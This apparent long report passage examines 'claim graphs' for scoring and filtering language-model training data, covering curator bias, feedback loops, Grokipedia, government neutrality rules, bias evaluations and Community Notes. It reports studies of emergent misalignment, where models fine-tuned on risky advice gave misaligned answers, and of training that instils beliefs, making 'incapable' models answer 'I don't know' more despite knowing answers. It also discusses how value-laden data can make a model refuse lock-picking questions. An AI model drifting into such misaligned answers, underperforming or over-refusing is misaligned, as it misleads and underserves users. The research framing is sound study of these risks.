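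*Features as Rewards* (2026) offers some hope that training on internal signals need not make answers worse. A judge model whose criteria included completeness and specificity as well as accuracy chose the trained model's answers over the original model's in 508 of 999 comparisons.

A true claim isn't necessarily a useful fine-tuning example, because its usefulness also depends on whether the model is already familiar with it. A claim graph doesn't measure familiarity, since it gives a claim the same score for every model. Keeping only claims to which the model already assigns a high probability can train it to stay within the information it already has, but can't correct its errors. For example, a model pretrained on the ulcer corpus would probably assign the bacterium claim a low probability, so the filter would tend to remove that claim.

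### Wrong advice and wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on false examples can damage a model's behaviour beyond the facts those examples state. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues released small models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do extreme sports. Wu, Li and colleagues later asked three of these models eight open-ended questions, collecting 800 answers from each (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, 2026). GPT-4o classified 8.9% of the answers as misaligned for the model trained on medical advice, 9.5% for extreme sports, 17.4% for financial advice and none for the original model.

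When training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside that task, researchers call it emergent misalignment. This may happen because the model learns what kind of adviser would give the answers it is trained on, as well as the answers themselves. A curator therefore has reason to remove a false medical answer even if plenty of other text corrects the error.

A claim filter would catch only some of this material. A checker can refute "This drug is safe at any dose", but an extractor that keeps only checkable statements would discard "Put your savings into one company" because it is a recommendation. Financial advice can be risky without containing any false statements, and the financial model had the highest rate of misaligned answers.

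### Beliefs that nobody stated

Wu and colleagues' own experiment, published in October 2026, used training text with even fewer claims that a fact-checker could check. It tested whether a model trained on a person's reactions to events would pick up the belief behind them. They chose six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites.

For each of six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held that belief. The situations and questions were the same for every belief. The researchers trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each set of reactions. The models then chose among six responses to new situations, including questions about coping, memory and the causes of events that were not among the training questions.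 They chose the response that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7% before training.

The training text almost never stated the beliefs. At most 1.2% of the replies for any belief contained words that named it, and an automatic screen had rejected replies that used belief labels or explained the speaker's thinking. But a reader could still infer the beliefs from many of the replies. When the researchers trained one model on only the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least, its choices still shifted by 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the more revealing half.

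The effect also appeared on factual questions. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to 817 multiple-choice questions. Models trained to seem incapable gave that option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained to seem capable, counting only questions that both could answer correctly without it. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 9.8% and 3.1%. The "incapable" and "capable" models knew about the same number of answers, and the phrase "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 "incapable" replies.

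A claim filter would miss nearly all of this. Suppose a reply to the late bus is "Typical. I should have planned for this." An extractor would probably find nothing to check. If it recorded a claim about the speaker, a fact-checker would find no evidence either way. The graph would not distinguish the "incapable" set from the "capable" set, although models trained on them behave differently. Deleting the few replies that state a belief would leave almost all the training text.

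Presenting the sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet, instead of as the model's own replies, still left a shift of 11.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, down from 22.0. The models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, so a test for emergent misalignment would not have detected the change.

The experiment has limits. Each training set came from a single belief, so it was much purer than most real data, and the main test measured which reply a model gave the highest probability, without having it write anything. The shift also shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the model had a different role. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses. Still, developers train assistants on examples of how a character speaks, and Wu and colleagues recommend auditing such examples for the beliefs they express as well as for their content. Such an audit requires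 judging a set of replies together, whereas a claim graph scores statements one at a time.

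## How a curator's worldview enters the graph and grows

A curator can bias a claim graph even if every verdict in it is correct, because somebody still has to choose the topics, the wording of the claims, the trusted sources and the cut-off. Most of these choices are probably not deliberate, since they seem obvious to people who already agree with one another.

### Choices that come before the scores

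Which claims the graph covers is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose that supporters of two political parties write equally many documents, and that one in ten documents on each side repeats a false claim. Suppose also that the graph covers 80% of the false claims popular with one party and 20% of those popular with the other. A curator who deletes every document with a refuted claim will remove 8% of the first side's documents and 2% of the second's, even though every verdict is correct.

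The wording of a claim can decide its verdict. A checker that reads "Minimum wages destroy jobs" as a universal rule can refute it with one study that finds no job losses. If the checker takes it to mean that they sometimes do, one study that finds some losses is enough to support it. A claim about a specific minimum wage increase in one city would be fairer to both sides, but merging paraphrases into one node tends to keep the broad version.

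The choice of seeds can matter more than either. In the small ulcer graph, using both textbooks as seeds raised their scores from 0.50 to 0.79 without any new evidence.

A curator who raises the score threshold to be careful also makes the corpus more one-sided. Suppose that pages taking view A have scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.00, and pages taking view B have scores spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.85. A threshold of 0.45 keeps all the A pages and 80% of the B pages, so an A page is 1.25 times as likely to be kept as a B page. At 0.55 the shares are 90% and 60%, and an A page is 1.5 times as likely to be kept. At 0.75 they are 50% and 20%, and it is 2.5 times as likely.

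### When a value gets a truth score

Alignment data contains many sentences like "An assistant should not explain how to pick a lock, because that encourages burglary." An extractor could split this into two claims: that such explanations encourage burglary, and that an assistant should not give them. Researchers could in principle test the first claim, but they could not test the second in the same way, because two people might agree on every burglary statistic and still disagree about how much a curious user's freedom is worth.

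A claim graph can score claims about what a model should do as well as factual claims. If the claim is that a model should refuse questions about lock-picking, a checker that searches the web will find some pages that recommend refusal and may return "supported". The formulas for repetition, authority and coherence apply equally to "should" claims. A score of 0.9 for such a claim would then mean that most of the trusted pages share a value, but it would look the same as a 0.9 for a factual claim about bacteria.

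The damage is greatest in preference data. Suppose one answer refuses to explain lock-picking, saying that assistants should not teach it, and another explains it, saying that adults can be trusted with it. If the first claim scores 0.9 and the second 0.4, a curator who ranks answers by their claim scores will mark the refusal as better. Training on thousands of such pairs would make the model more cautious, and the curator would record the change as an improvement in accuracy.

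Some philosophers think moral claims are true or false in much the same way as claims about ulcers, but even they would settle a moral question by argument, and few would settle it by counting web pages.

Leaving value claims out of the graph, as extractors for fact-checking usually do, is safer but not neutral. Somebody has to decide which claims are factual and which are value claims, and many sentences could be either. "The company exploits its workers" may be a statement about wages, a moral judgement or both. An essay made entirely of value judgements would also go unscored, even though an essay that gave factual reasons for the same judgements would be scored. Confidence scores do not help to separate factual claims from value claims, since the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave about the same confidence to political value judgements as to maths.

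A better option is to record who holds the value. "Most people in this survey think assistants should refuse" is a claim someone can check. Recording values this way leaves the curator to decide openly which ones to train into the model.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Developers often measure automated fact-checkers against professional ones. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared verdicts from PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had verdicts from both outlets. On those statements, the outlets' agreement had a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance), which is low by social science standards.

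Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a much more encouraging result in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and only one pair of verdicts conflicted after they allowed for small differences in ratings.

The two findings can be reconciled. Snopes checks many viral rumours, such as doctored photographs, which have clearer answers than politicians' statements. Lee and colleagues also set aside small differences, whereas Lim counted them. Fact-checkers seem to contradict each other rarely but often disagree about degree. Those disagreements still matter to a curator, because if the threshold is in the middle of the scale, the choice between "half true" and "mostly false" can decide whether a page is kept or deleted.

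Lim's figure for overlap may be the more important one. If two outlets mostly check different statements, graphs built from their verdicts will cover different claims, even if the outlets agree on the statements they both check.

People also disagree about simpler questions than whether a claim is true, such as what type of source it cites. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Two AI models sorted citations into types, such as news or opinion, and two people repeated the task on 200 of them. The people agreed with each other on 90% of the citations where the models had agreed, but on only 30% of those where the models had disagreed. A curator who trusts news above opinion would need to tell them apart, but the hard cases may have no settled answer.

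### Whose writing passes

Quality filters are the best evidence that a worldview can enter without anyone intending it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. It is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish a reference collection from random web pages, then gives high scores to pages that resemble the collection. The collection acted much like a claim graph's seeds and consisted of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

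The researchers then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the social factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

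Subject matter had a much bigger effect. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, after the researchers allowed for length and style.

Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for news outlets with high and low ratings for factual reliability, so there was little sign that it favoured accurate writing, which might have justified its social slant. School newspapers are an unusual test, and developers have since replaced this filter with others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines ten filters, some earlier and some later than this one, using the self-descriptions of people and organisations on 10.3 million websites. Some quality classifiers in effect selected by topic, and programs meant to identify English missed some of the English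 written in certain parts of the world.

Removing the filter would not make the corpus neutral, because unfiltered web text over-represents people with the time, money and freedom to publish, and governments that publish the same article thousands of times. Gururangan and colleagues argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some view of whose language matters, and that no corpus suits every purpose. This is a good reply to the objection that claim graphs are flawed merely because they involve judgement, but it doesn't show that a particular curator's choices produce a better corpus than unfiltered web text.

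### The feedback loop

A slant in one corpus may be tolerable if it doesn't grow, but it can grow if models write later models' training text.

Suppose that 60% of the documents on some question take view A and 40% take view B. A filter keeps 90% of the A documents and 60% of the B documents. Out of 100 documents, 54 for A and 24 for B remain, so A's share rises to 54/78, or 69%. A model trains on these and writes the next corpus in the same proportions, and the filter runs again. Each round multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After *n* rounds the odds are

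1.5 × 1.5ⁿ,

where the first 1.5 is the original ratio of 60 to 40. After five rounds they are about 11.4 to 1, which gives A 92% of the corpus. The filter has become no stricter, and no new evidence for A has appeared.

This calculation assumes that the model writes all of each new corpus, that it reproduces the proportions it learned, and that the filter rejects new B documents at the same rate as old ones. The table shows A's share of the filtered corpus when some of these assumptions change.

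| Round | All text from the model | Half the text is fresh | New B documents pass as often as A | Keep rates equal each view's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 84% | 75% | 69% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 76% | 69% | over 99.9% |

Fresh text weakens the loop considerably. If people write half of each new corpus, and 60% of them still take view A, view A's share settles at about 76%. It would settle at 93% if they wrote only a tenth, and at 70% if they wrote nine tenths. This works only while people form their opinions separately from the models, rather than repeating what chatbots tell them.

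The loop can also stop because the surviving B documents are not typical. They passed the filter, so a model that learns from them may write B documents that pass too, which would keep the share at 69%. But view B may have changed. If the filter had removed every page on which a doctor said that bacteria cause ulcers and kept those saying that bacteria might cause them, the model would have learned only the cautious version.

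In the last column, scores depend on repetition, and the chance of keeping a document equals the share of the corpus that takes its view. The first round is the same as before because 60/40 happens to equal 90/60. But B's score falls as it gets rarer, so the odds of A are squared every round, and B has almost vanished by the third. A curator who retrained a quality classifier on each new corpus would risk a similar result.

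A model can also cause this narrowing without a filter. If it always gives its most likely answer, an answer with a 60% share rises to 100% in one round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost the rarer kinds of text first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this collapse does not occur if developers add the new text to the original data instead of replacing it. Keeping the originals should likewise slow the loop in a claim graph, as long as the curator does not keep filtering them with scores derived from the newer text.

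The loop increases agreement with A whether A is true or false. If A is true, the loop removes errors, as a curator would want, but the growing agreement doesn't show which case holds. In the ulcer corpus, where one page in five named the bacterium, the fixed filter would cut that share to about 3% in five rounds. A newcomer who then examined the corpus would see an overwhelming consensus and could not tell how much of it the filter had created.

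### Grok and Grokipedia

In June 2025, Musk announced the most ambitious public plan for such a loop. xAI would use its language model Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", which he defined as politically incorrect but true. Even if every submission had been true, the collection would have been slanted, because the request selected facts for being politically incorrect.

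Earlier that year, an xAI employee had added a rule to Grok's hidden instructions telling it to ignore any source that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change, called it unauthorised and reversed it. In a claim graph, the equivalent would be setting the trust score of those sources to zero.

xAI did carry out a version of the rewriting. Musk told a conference that Grok would read a page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and then correct it, according to Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*. After the launch of Grokipedia he said that Grok had gone through the million most popular Wikipedia articles to "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), who reviewed a sample for PolitiFact, found that many articles were near copies of Wikipedia's and that the additions were often opinionated or lacked support from the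 sources cited.

Some evidence supports Musk's complaint about Wikipedia. A 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians with more positive sentiment than right-leaning ones, which it called suggestive evidence of bias. Sentiment is a weak measure of bias, since an accurate article about a scandal will sound negative. But a curator who used Wikipedia as a seed without further thought would import whatever slant it has.

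Grokipedia's sources show how much the choice of curator can change. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly the whole site within days of its launch and compared its citations with Wikipedia's. Sources that Wikipedia's editors call "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one source on the editors' blacklist, against 0.6% on Wikipedia. The gap was wider among articles without a notice crediting Wikipedia, at 11.7% against 0.9%. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times.

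Wikipedia's editors wrote that list, so the comparison partly measures whether Grokipedia follows Wikipedia's rules. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside ratings of news sites. Well-rated sites supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap in the same direction. Very low-rated sites supplied only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, though that was three times their share on Wikipedia.

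The later comparison by Mehdizadeh and colleagues covers 1,000 heavily edited topics in September 2026. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's share of academic works was about 2.7 times Grokipedia's, while Grokipedia's share of posts, forum comments and other material from private individuals was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn that these categories describe the type of sources, not their quality.

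The two studies' findings on scholarly sourcing appear to conflict. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. One likely reason is that Wikipedia cites many scholarly books through links to Google Books or the Internet Archive. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted the books themselves, while Triedman and Mantzarlis counted the domains hosting them. The samples and dates also differ. Still, a curator could reach opposite conclusions about which encyclopedia is more scholarly, depending on what they count as a source.

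A well-sourced article can still be wrong, and nobody has measured the accuracy of the whole site. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), the journalist who founded PolitiFact, reports finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's much shorter article had none. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. But he also thought that Grokipedia included worthwhile details that Wikipedia had missed, and that it could balance some articles. Adair was unusually well placed to check his own biography, but one biography is little evidence either way about the site as a whole.

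By early 2026, Grok was also deciding which suggested changes to accept, and more than three-quarters of them were its own, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted only two-thirds of its own suggestions, compared with 70% of those from people. Still, a model that judges its own edits will tend to miss the errors that led it to make them.

Nobody outside the company seems to know whether Grok has been trained on its own rewritten encyclopedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues call Grok's training data undisclosed. In August 2026 the company, now named SpaceXAI, issued a *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) for a model released in Europe, but it gives the amount of text only in broad bands. Musk has more recently emphasized other material in public. He said in August that 25 years of engineering data from his rocket company SpaceX would go into Grok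 5, which was still unreleased in December, as 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese trade report, notes.

Grokipedia could also reach other models indirectly, because chatbots cite it in their answers, people copy those answers onto web pages, and developers collect web pages for training. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes a March 2026 analysis that counted about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI search and similar systems, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. Since Grokipedia had only about one seventieth as many citations, its effect on what models learn about a typical subject is probably small, but it may be larger for obscure people and places that few other pages describe.

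### Governments that define truth or neutrality

A state can curate training data itself or set goals for other curators. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and providers to take steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed. The final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy.

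Technical standards attach numbers to these phrases. Under guidance from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in force from November 2025, developers should sample a source before using it and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That category includes false and harmful information as well as content that damages the image of the state. A news site could therefore fail if six of its 100 articles embarrassed the government and the rest were harmless. A claim graph would make such a rule easier to apply, since developers could use it to find the six articles and trace the same claims to other sites. It would also combine judgements about truth and loyalty in one score, and a model trained on the remaining text could not separate them.

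The United States has taken a narrower approach. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its first principle is that models should be truthful when users ask for facts, and should admit uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Its second is that models should be neutral and nonpartisan, and that developers should not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

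The first principle is hard to object to, and the order gives a fair example of a failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Neutrality is harder to define. The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a dogma to avoid and lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading, with no comparable list from the political right. Some of the listed ideas include claims that researchers can test, such as whether employers respond differently to identical job applications. A curator who gave the whole heading a low score would be treating evidence as ideology, but it would also be a mistake to score every statement under it as fact.

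The order lets a company meet the neutrality requirement through disclosure, for example by publishing a model's instructions and test results. Disclosure is a more modest and realistic demand than neutrality, because a buyer can read a list of judgements and decide whether to accept them even if nobody could agree on what a neutral list would be.

### Whether anyone can look inside

Disclosure is also the best argument for an explicit claim graph. A reader who disputes the score of the bacterium claim could see that two textbooks are seeds, remove them and run the program again. If the score changes from 0.29 to 0.50, the dispute is about the textbooks, which people can debate. A neural classifier that gave the same page a low score would give the reader no comparable starting point. Gururangan and colleagues had to run hundreds of thousands of articles through their filter and compare the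 results to detect its slant.

But the graph has to be public and its history has to be stable. Grokipedia shows readers a log of suggested changes to each article, but DiResta and Robertson found that many edits Grok had accepted now appeared as rejected, apparently because a rewrite of the site in March 2026 had removed the passages those edits referred to. In several cases the changes were still in the articles. On 24 April the site stopped deciding on suggestions without announcing it, and by August about 13,000 were waiting. It started again in late September.

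Parts of the graph can also escape inspection. Language models create the edges, and why a model labels two claims contradictory is no clearer than why a classifier produces a given label. A public graph with a billion claims would also probably have very few people checking it. On Grokipedia, 13 contributors made 42.6% of the edit requests from humans. If a similarly small group checked the graph, their interests would determine which of the curator's mistakes were found.

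## Testing a claim graph before training on it

A curator can look for mistakes in a claim graph without waiting for outsiders to find them. Many of the graph's weaknesses come from using a proxy for truth, such as repetition or the curator's own trust. A tester can change the proxy, keep the evidence the same and see whether the scores change. None of these tests is an established benchmark for claim graphs, so the procedures and pass marks are proposals, but researchers have run tests closely resembling several of them on language models.

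### Adding copies and swapping seeds

In a duplication test, the tester picks a few hundred claims, adds many copies of one page for each claim that makes it, and rebuilds the graph. Some copies should be exact, some reworded and some on new websites, because each kind can get past a different defence. As a control, the tester adds independent confirmations of other claims, such as a new trial by a separate team. Scores should barely change for the copied claims and should rise for the confirmed ones, so a graph whose scores never change also fails.

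Simple voting fails badly when pages are copied. With an accuracy of 0.7 for every page, the ulcer corpus gave odds of about 2,050 to 1 against the bacterium being the cause, and nine copies of one page supporting the bacterium would make the odds even. The tester should count this as a failure even though the score moved towards the truth, because nine copies of a crank's page would shift the odds just as much. With the copy detection described earlier, any number of copies would change the odds by a factor of at most 1.24, compared with 2.33 for one independent confirmation.

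Schuster and colleagues' experiment with repeated tables was in effect a duplication test on language models, and the models did poorly on both halves. A second copy of one user's table shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points, while crediting a single table to two users shifted it by only 6. Fine-tuning a small model to answer the same way with and without the repeated table, and prompting it to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) has models act as Twitter users whose feeds keep showing the same statement, and reports that the effect of repetition depends on the model.

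In a seed-swap test, the tester replaces the seeds with another set that a reasonable curator might have chosen, and counts the verdicts that flip. In the small ulcer graph, replacing the two textbooks with the three bacterium pages swaps the scores of 0.79 and 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, all five verdicts flip.

Some flips are desirable, because replacing textbooks with horoscopes should change the verdicts. The tester should also try swapping one standard textbook for another. If verdicts flip after that swap, the graph is unstable. If they flip only when the new seeds favour a different theory, the curator's choice of seeds is determining the verdicts. In either case, the graph fails the test if the curator deletes text because of a verdict that flipped.

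Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of source labels by asking each question with and without them and subtracting one probability from the other. A curator could likewise subtract the score without seeds from the score with them, and publish the difference alongside each score. With the textbooks as seeds, the difference is +0.29 for the textbooks and −0.21 for the bacterium pages.

### A corpus frozen in the past

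A tester could also build the graph from text written before, say, 1985 and check its scores against what researchers have learned since. The hard part is keeping later knowledge out, because a language model from 2026 that extracts or judges the claims was trained on later findings, such as what causes ulcers.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how to look for such leaks. It describes TypewriterLM, a model pretrained on historical text, and a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can recall an event from after its cut-off date, modern text must have got into its training data. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account of it. A current Gemini model helped select the events, so the test favours events that people still write about.

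A list of overturned claims would have the same problem, because people remember the ulcer story better than the many failed challenges to medical opinion. The tester therefore needs both successful and failed challenges. Suppose that 100 claims challenged the consensus in 1985 and ten later proved true. A graph that gave all 100 a score of 0.9 would do very well on those ten and very badly on the other 90. Scores of 0.1 would be well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the claims turned out to be true, while scores of 0.01 would be far too confident that the claims were false.

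But deleting low-scoring claims can be unsafe even when the scores are well calibrated. A curator who deletes every claim scored below 0.5 would lose all ten winners with either of the last two graphs. The tester should therefore check the filtered corpus as well as the scores, and count it as a failure if the later winners are missing.

### Training matched models

The most direct test is to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, with the same model size, settings and amount of computation. A third model, trained on a corpus with the same amount of text deleted at random, shows how much of any difference comes from the scores. Each version needs several training runs. On 1,000 questions answered with about 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

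In such comparisons of other filters, Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of five standard filters disappeared for larger models after enough training. Garrod and colleagues' filter, which used an accuracy score, produced a small average gain, with one run per condition. A test of a claim graph should also compare calibration. If filtering raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 72% but its average confidence from 70% to 85%, the main effect is to make the model overconfident.

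Contested questions need another kind of measure, and two developers published candidates in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
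- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Strongly charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask slanted political questions.

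Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. A model is even-handed if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

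Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these answers, including its own. Its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most over Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but did not do what the prompt asked. Fortune (2025) notes that both companies also had a commercial reason to publish good scores, because the Trump administration had introduced its neutrality rules for government purchases.

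Results vary with how slant is defined. Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business measured it by asking users what they perceived, and users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning.

A curator could run the paired prompts on the filtered and unfiltered models. Both should run without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because Anthropic found that these can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. On the ulcer corpus, the curator could ask each model for the best case for acid and the best case for the bacterium. If the filter had deleted all three bacterium pages, the filtered model would probably write a good essay for acid and a thin one for the bacterium. That would be a clear failure, but a high score would not show that a model is right, since a model could defend a flat Earth and a round one equally well.

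### How Community Notes scores a note

A claim graph could combine people's judgements the way Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, does. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, predict the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

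*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a constant, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a spectrum of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side.

The program chooses all these numbers to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large terms. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint term. The lower penalty means that ratings are explained by viewpoint where possible. A note counts as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

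Suppose that *μ* is 0.3, that every rater has a leniency of 0, and that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters one of +1. Fitting the last two terms to three invented notes gives these results:

| Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Note term *i*ₙ | Viewpoint term *f*ₙ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | no raters | 0.12 | −0.58 | Needs more ratings |
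| 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.20 | −0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.49 | 0 | Helpful |

A simple vote would rank the first note highest, with 100% approval, and tie the other two at 80%. The first note could have earned its ratings by being good or merely by being left-wing. Because the model penalizes viewpoint less heavily, it attributes five-sixths of the note's appeal to *f*ₙ. Even a million more left-wing raters would not raise its note term above 0.12.

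If sources replaced raters and claims replaced notes, a network of like-minded websites would have the same difficulty promoting a claim. But the network could still fake diversity or vote against claims it opposes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which a small share of low-quality raters kept helpful notes from appearing.

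### Accurate notes, few of them

The notes that do appear seem to be good. Reviewers including a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor examined 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that they judged 97.5% entirely accurate. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey experiment, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In an earlier round, the figure was 41%, but the researchers had used that round to choose the algorithm for selecting notes.

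Coverage is much worse. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in October 2026 that 93.1% of the false posts it found on X about the US midterm elections had no note, and only 13 had one (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one reach helpful status. Instagram's version covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

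Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful. About four in five were undecided.

Low coverage is less of a problem for a curator than for a social network, because an undecided claim can stay in the corpus at full weight, as a claim marked "not enough evidence" can. But the gaps are concentrated in polarising subjects, where accurate notes are least likely to appear. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), a note that calls a post accurate also cannot get helpful status, so a post without a note may be true, false or unexamined. A claim graph would need to accept verdicts that a claim is true as well as verdicts that it is false.

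Verdicts can change too, because X recalculates the note terms as new ratings arrive. X can take a note down quickly, but a curator who had trained on the earlier verdict would have to retrain the model to undo its effect.

AI now writes many of the notes. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 a single AI writer built by X's own team produced 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful. People still rate the notes, and the AI writer has to earn its access like any outside program. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. The company therefore has considerable influence over which claims get a note, even though it does not decide the ratings.

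### Agreement across a divide

Opponents can also agree on a false claim. In 1985, left-wing and right-wing doctors would have agreed, wrongly, that acid causes ulcers. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish fact-checking, which relies on evidence to establish truth, from Community Notes, which relies on consensus among people with different perspectives. The method discounts errors that follow a divide it has learned, but it doesn't correct for errors that both sides share. It can also hold back a true claim indefinitely because one side dislikes it.

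Somebody also has to choose which divide matters. X's model places viewpoints along one line, which mostly separates left from right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) added a second line and refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, and it predicted unseen ratings better. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions.

Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it. Some of the unpublished notes may simply be less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show them. But a model with only one line records a note that divides raters on the second as mildly unpopular, and does not show that one group finds it helpful. For ulcers, the useful divide might have been between stomach specialists and microbiologists,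 which a model of party politics would not find.

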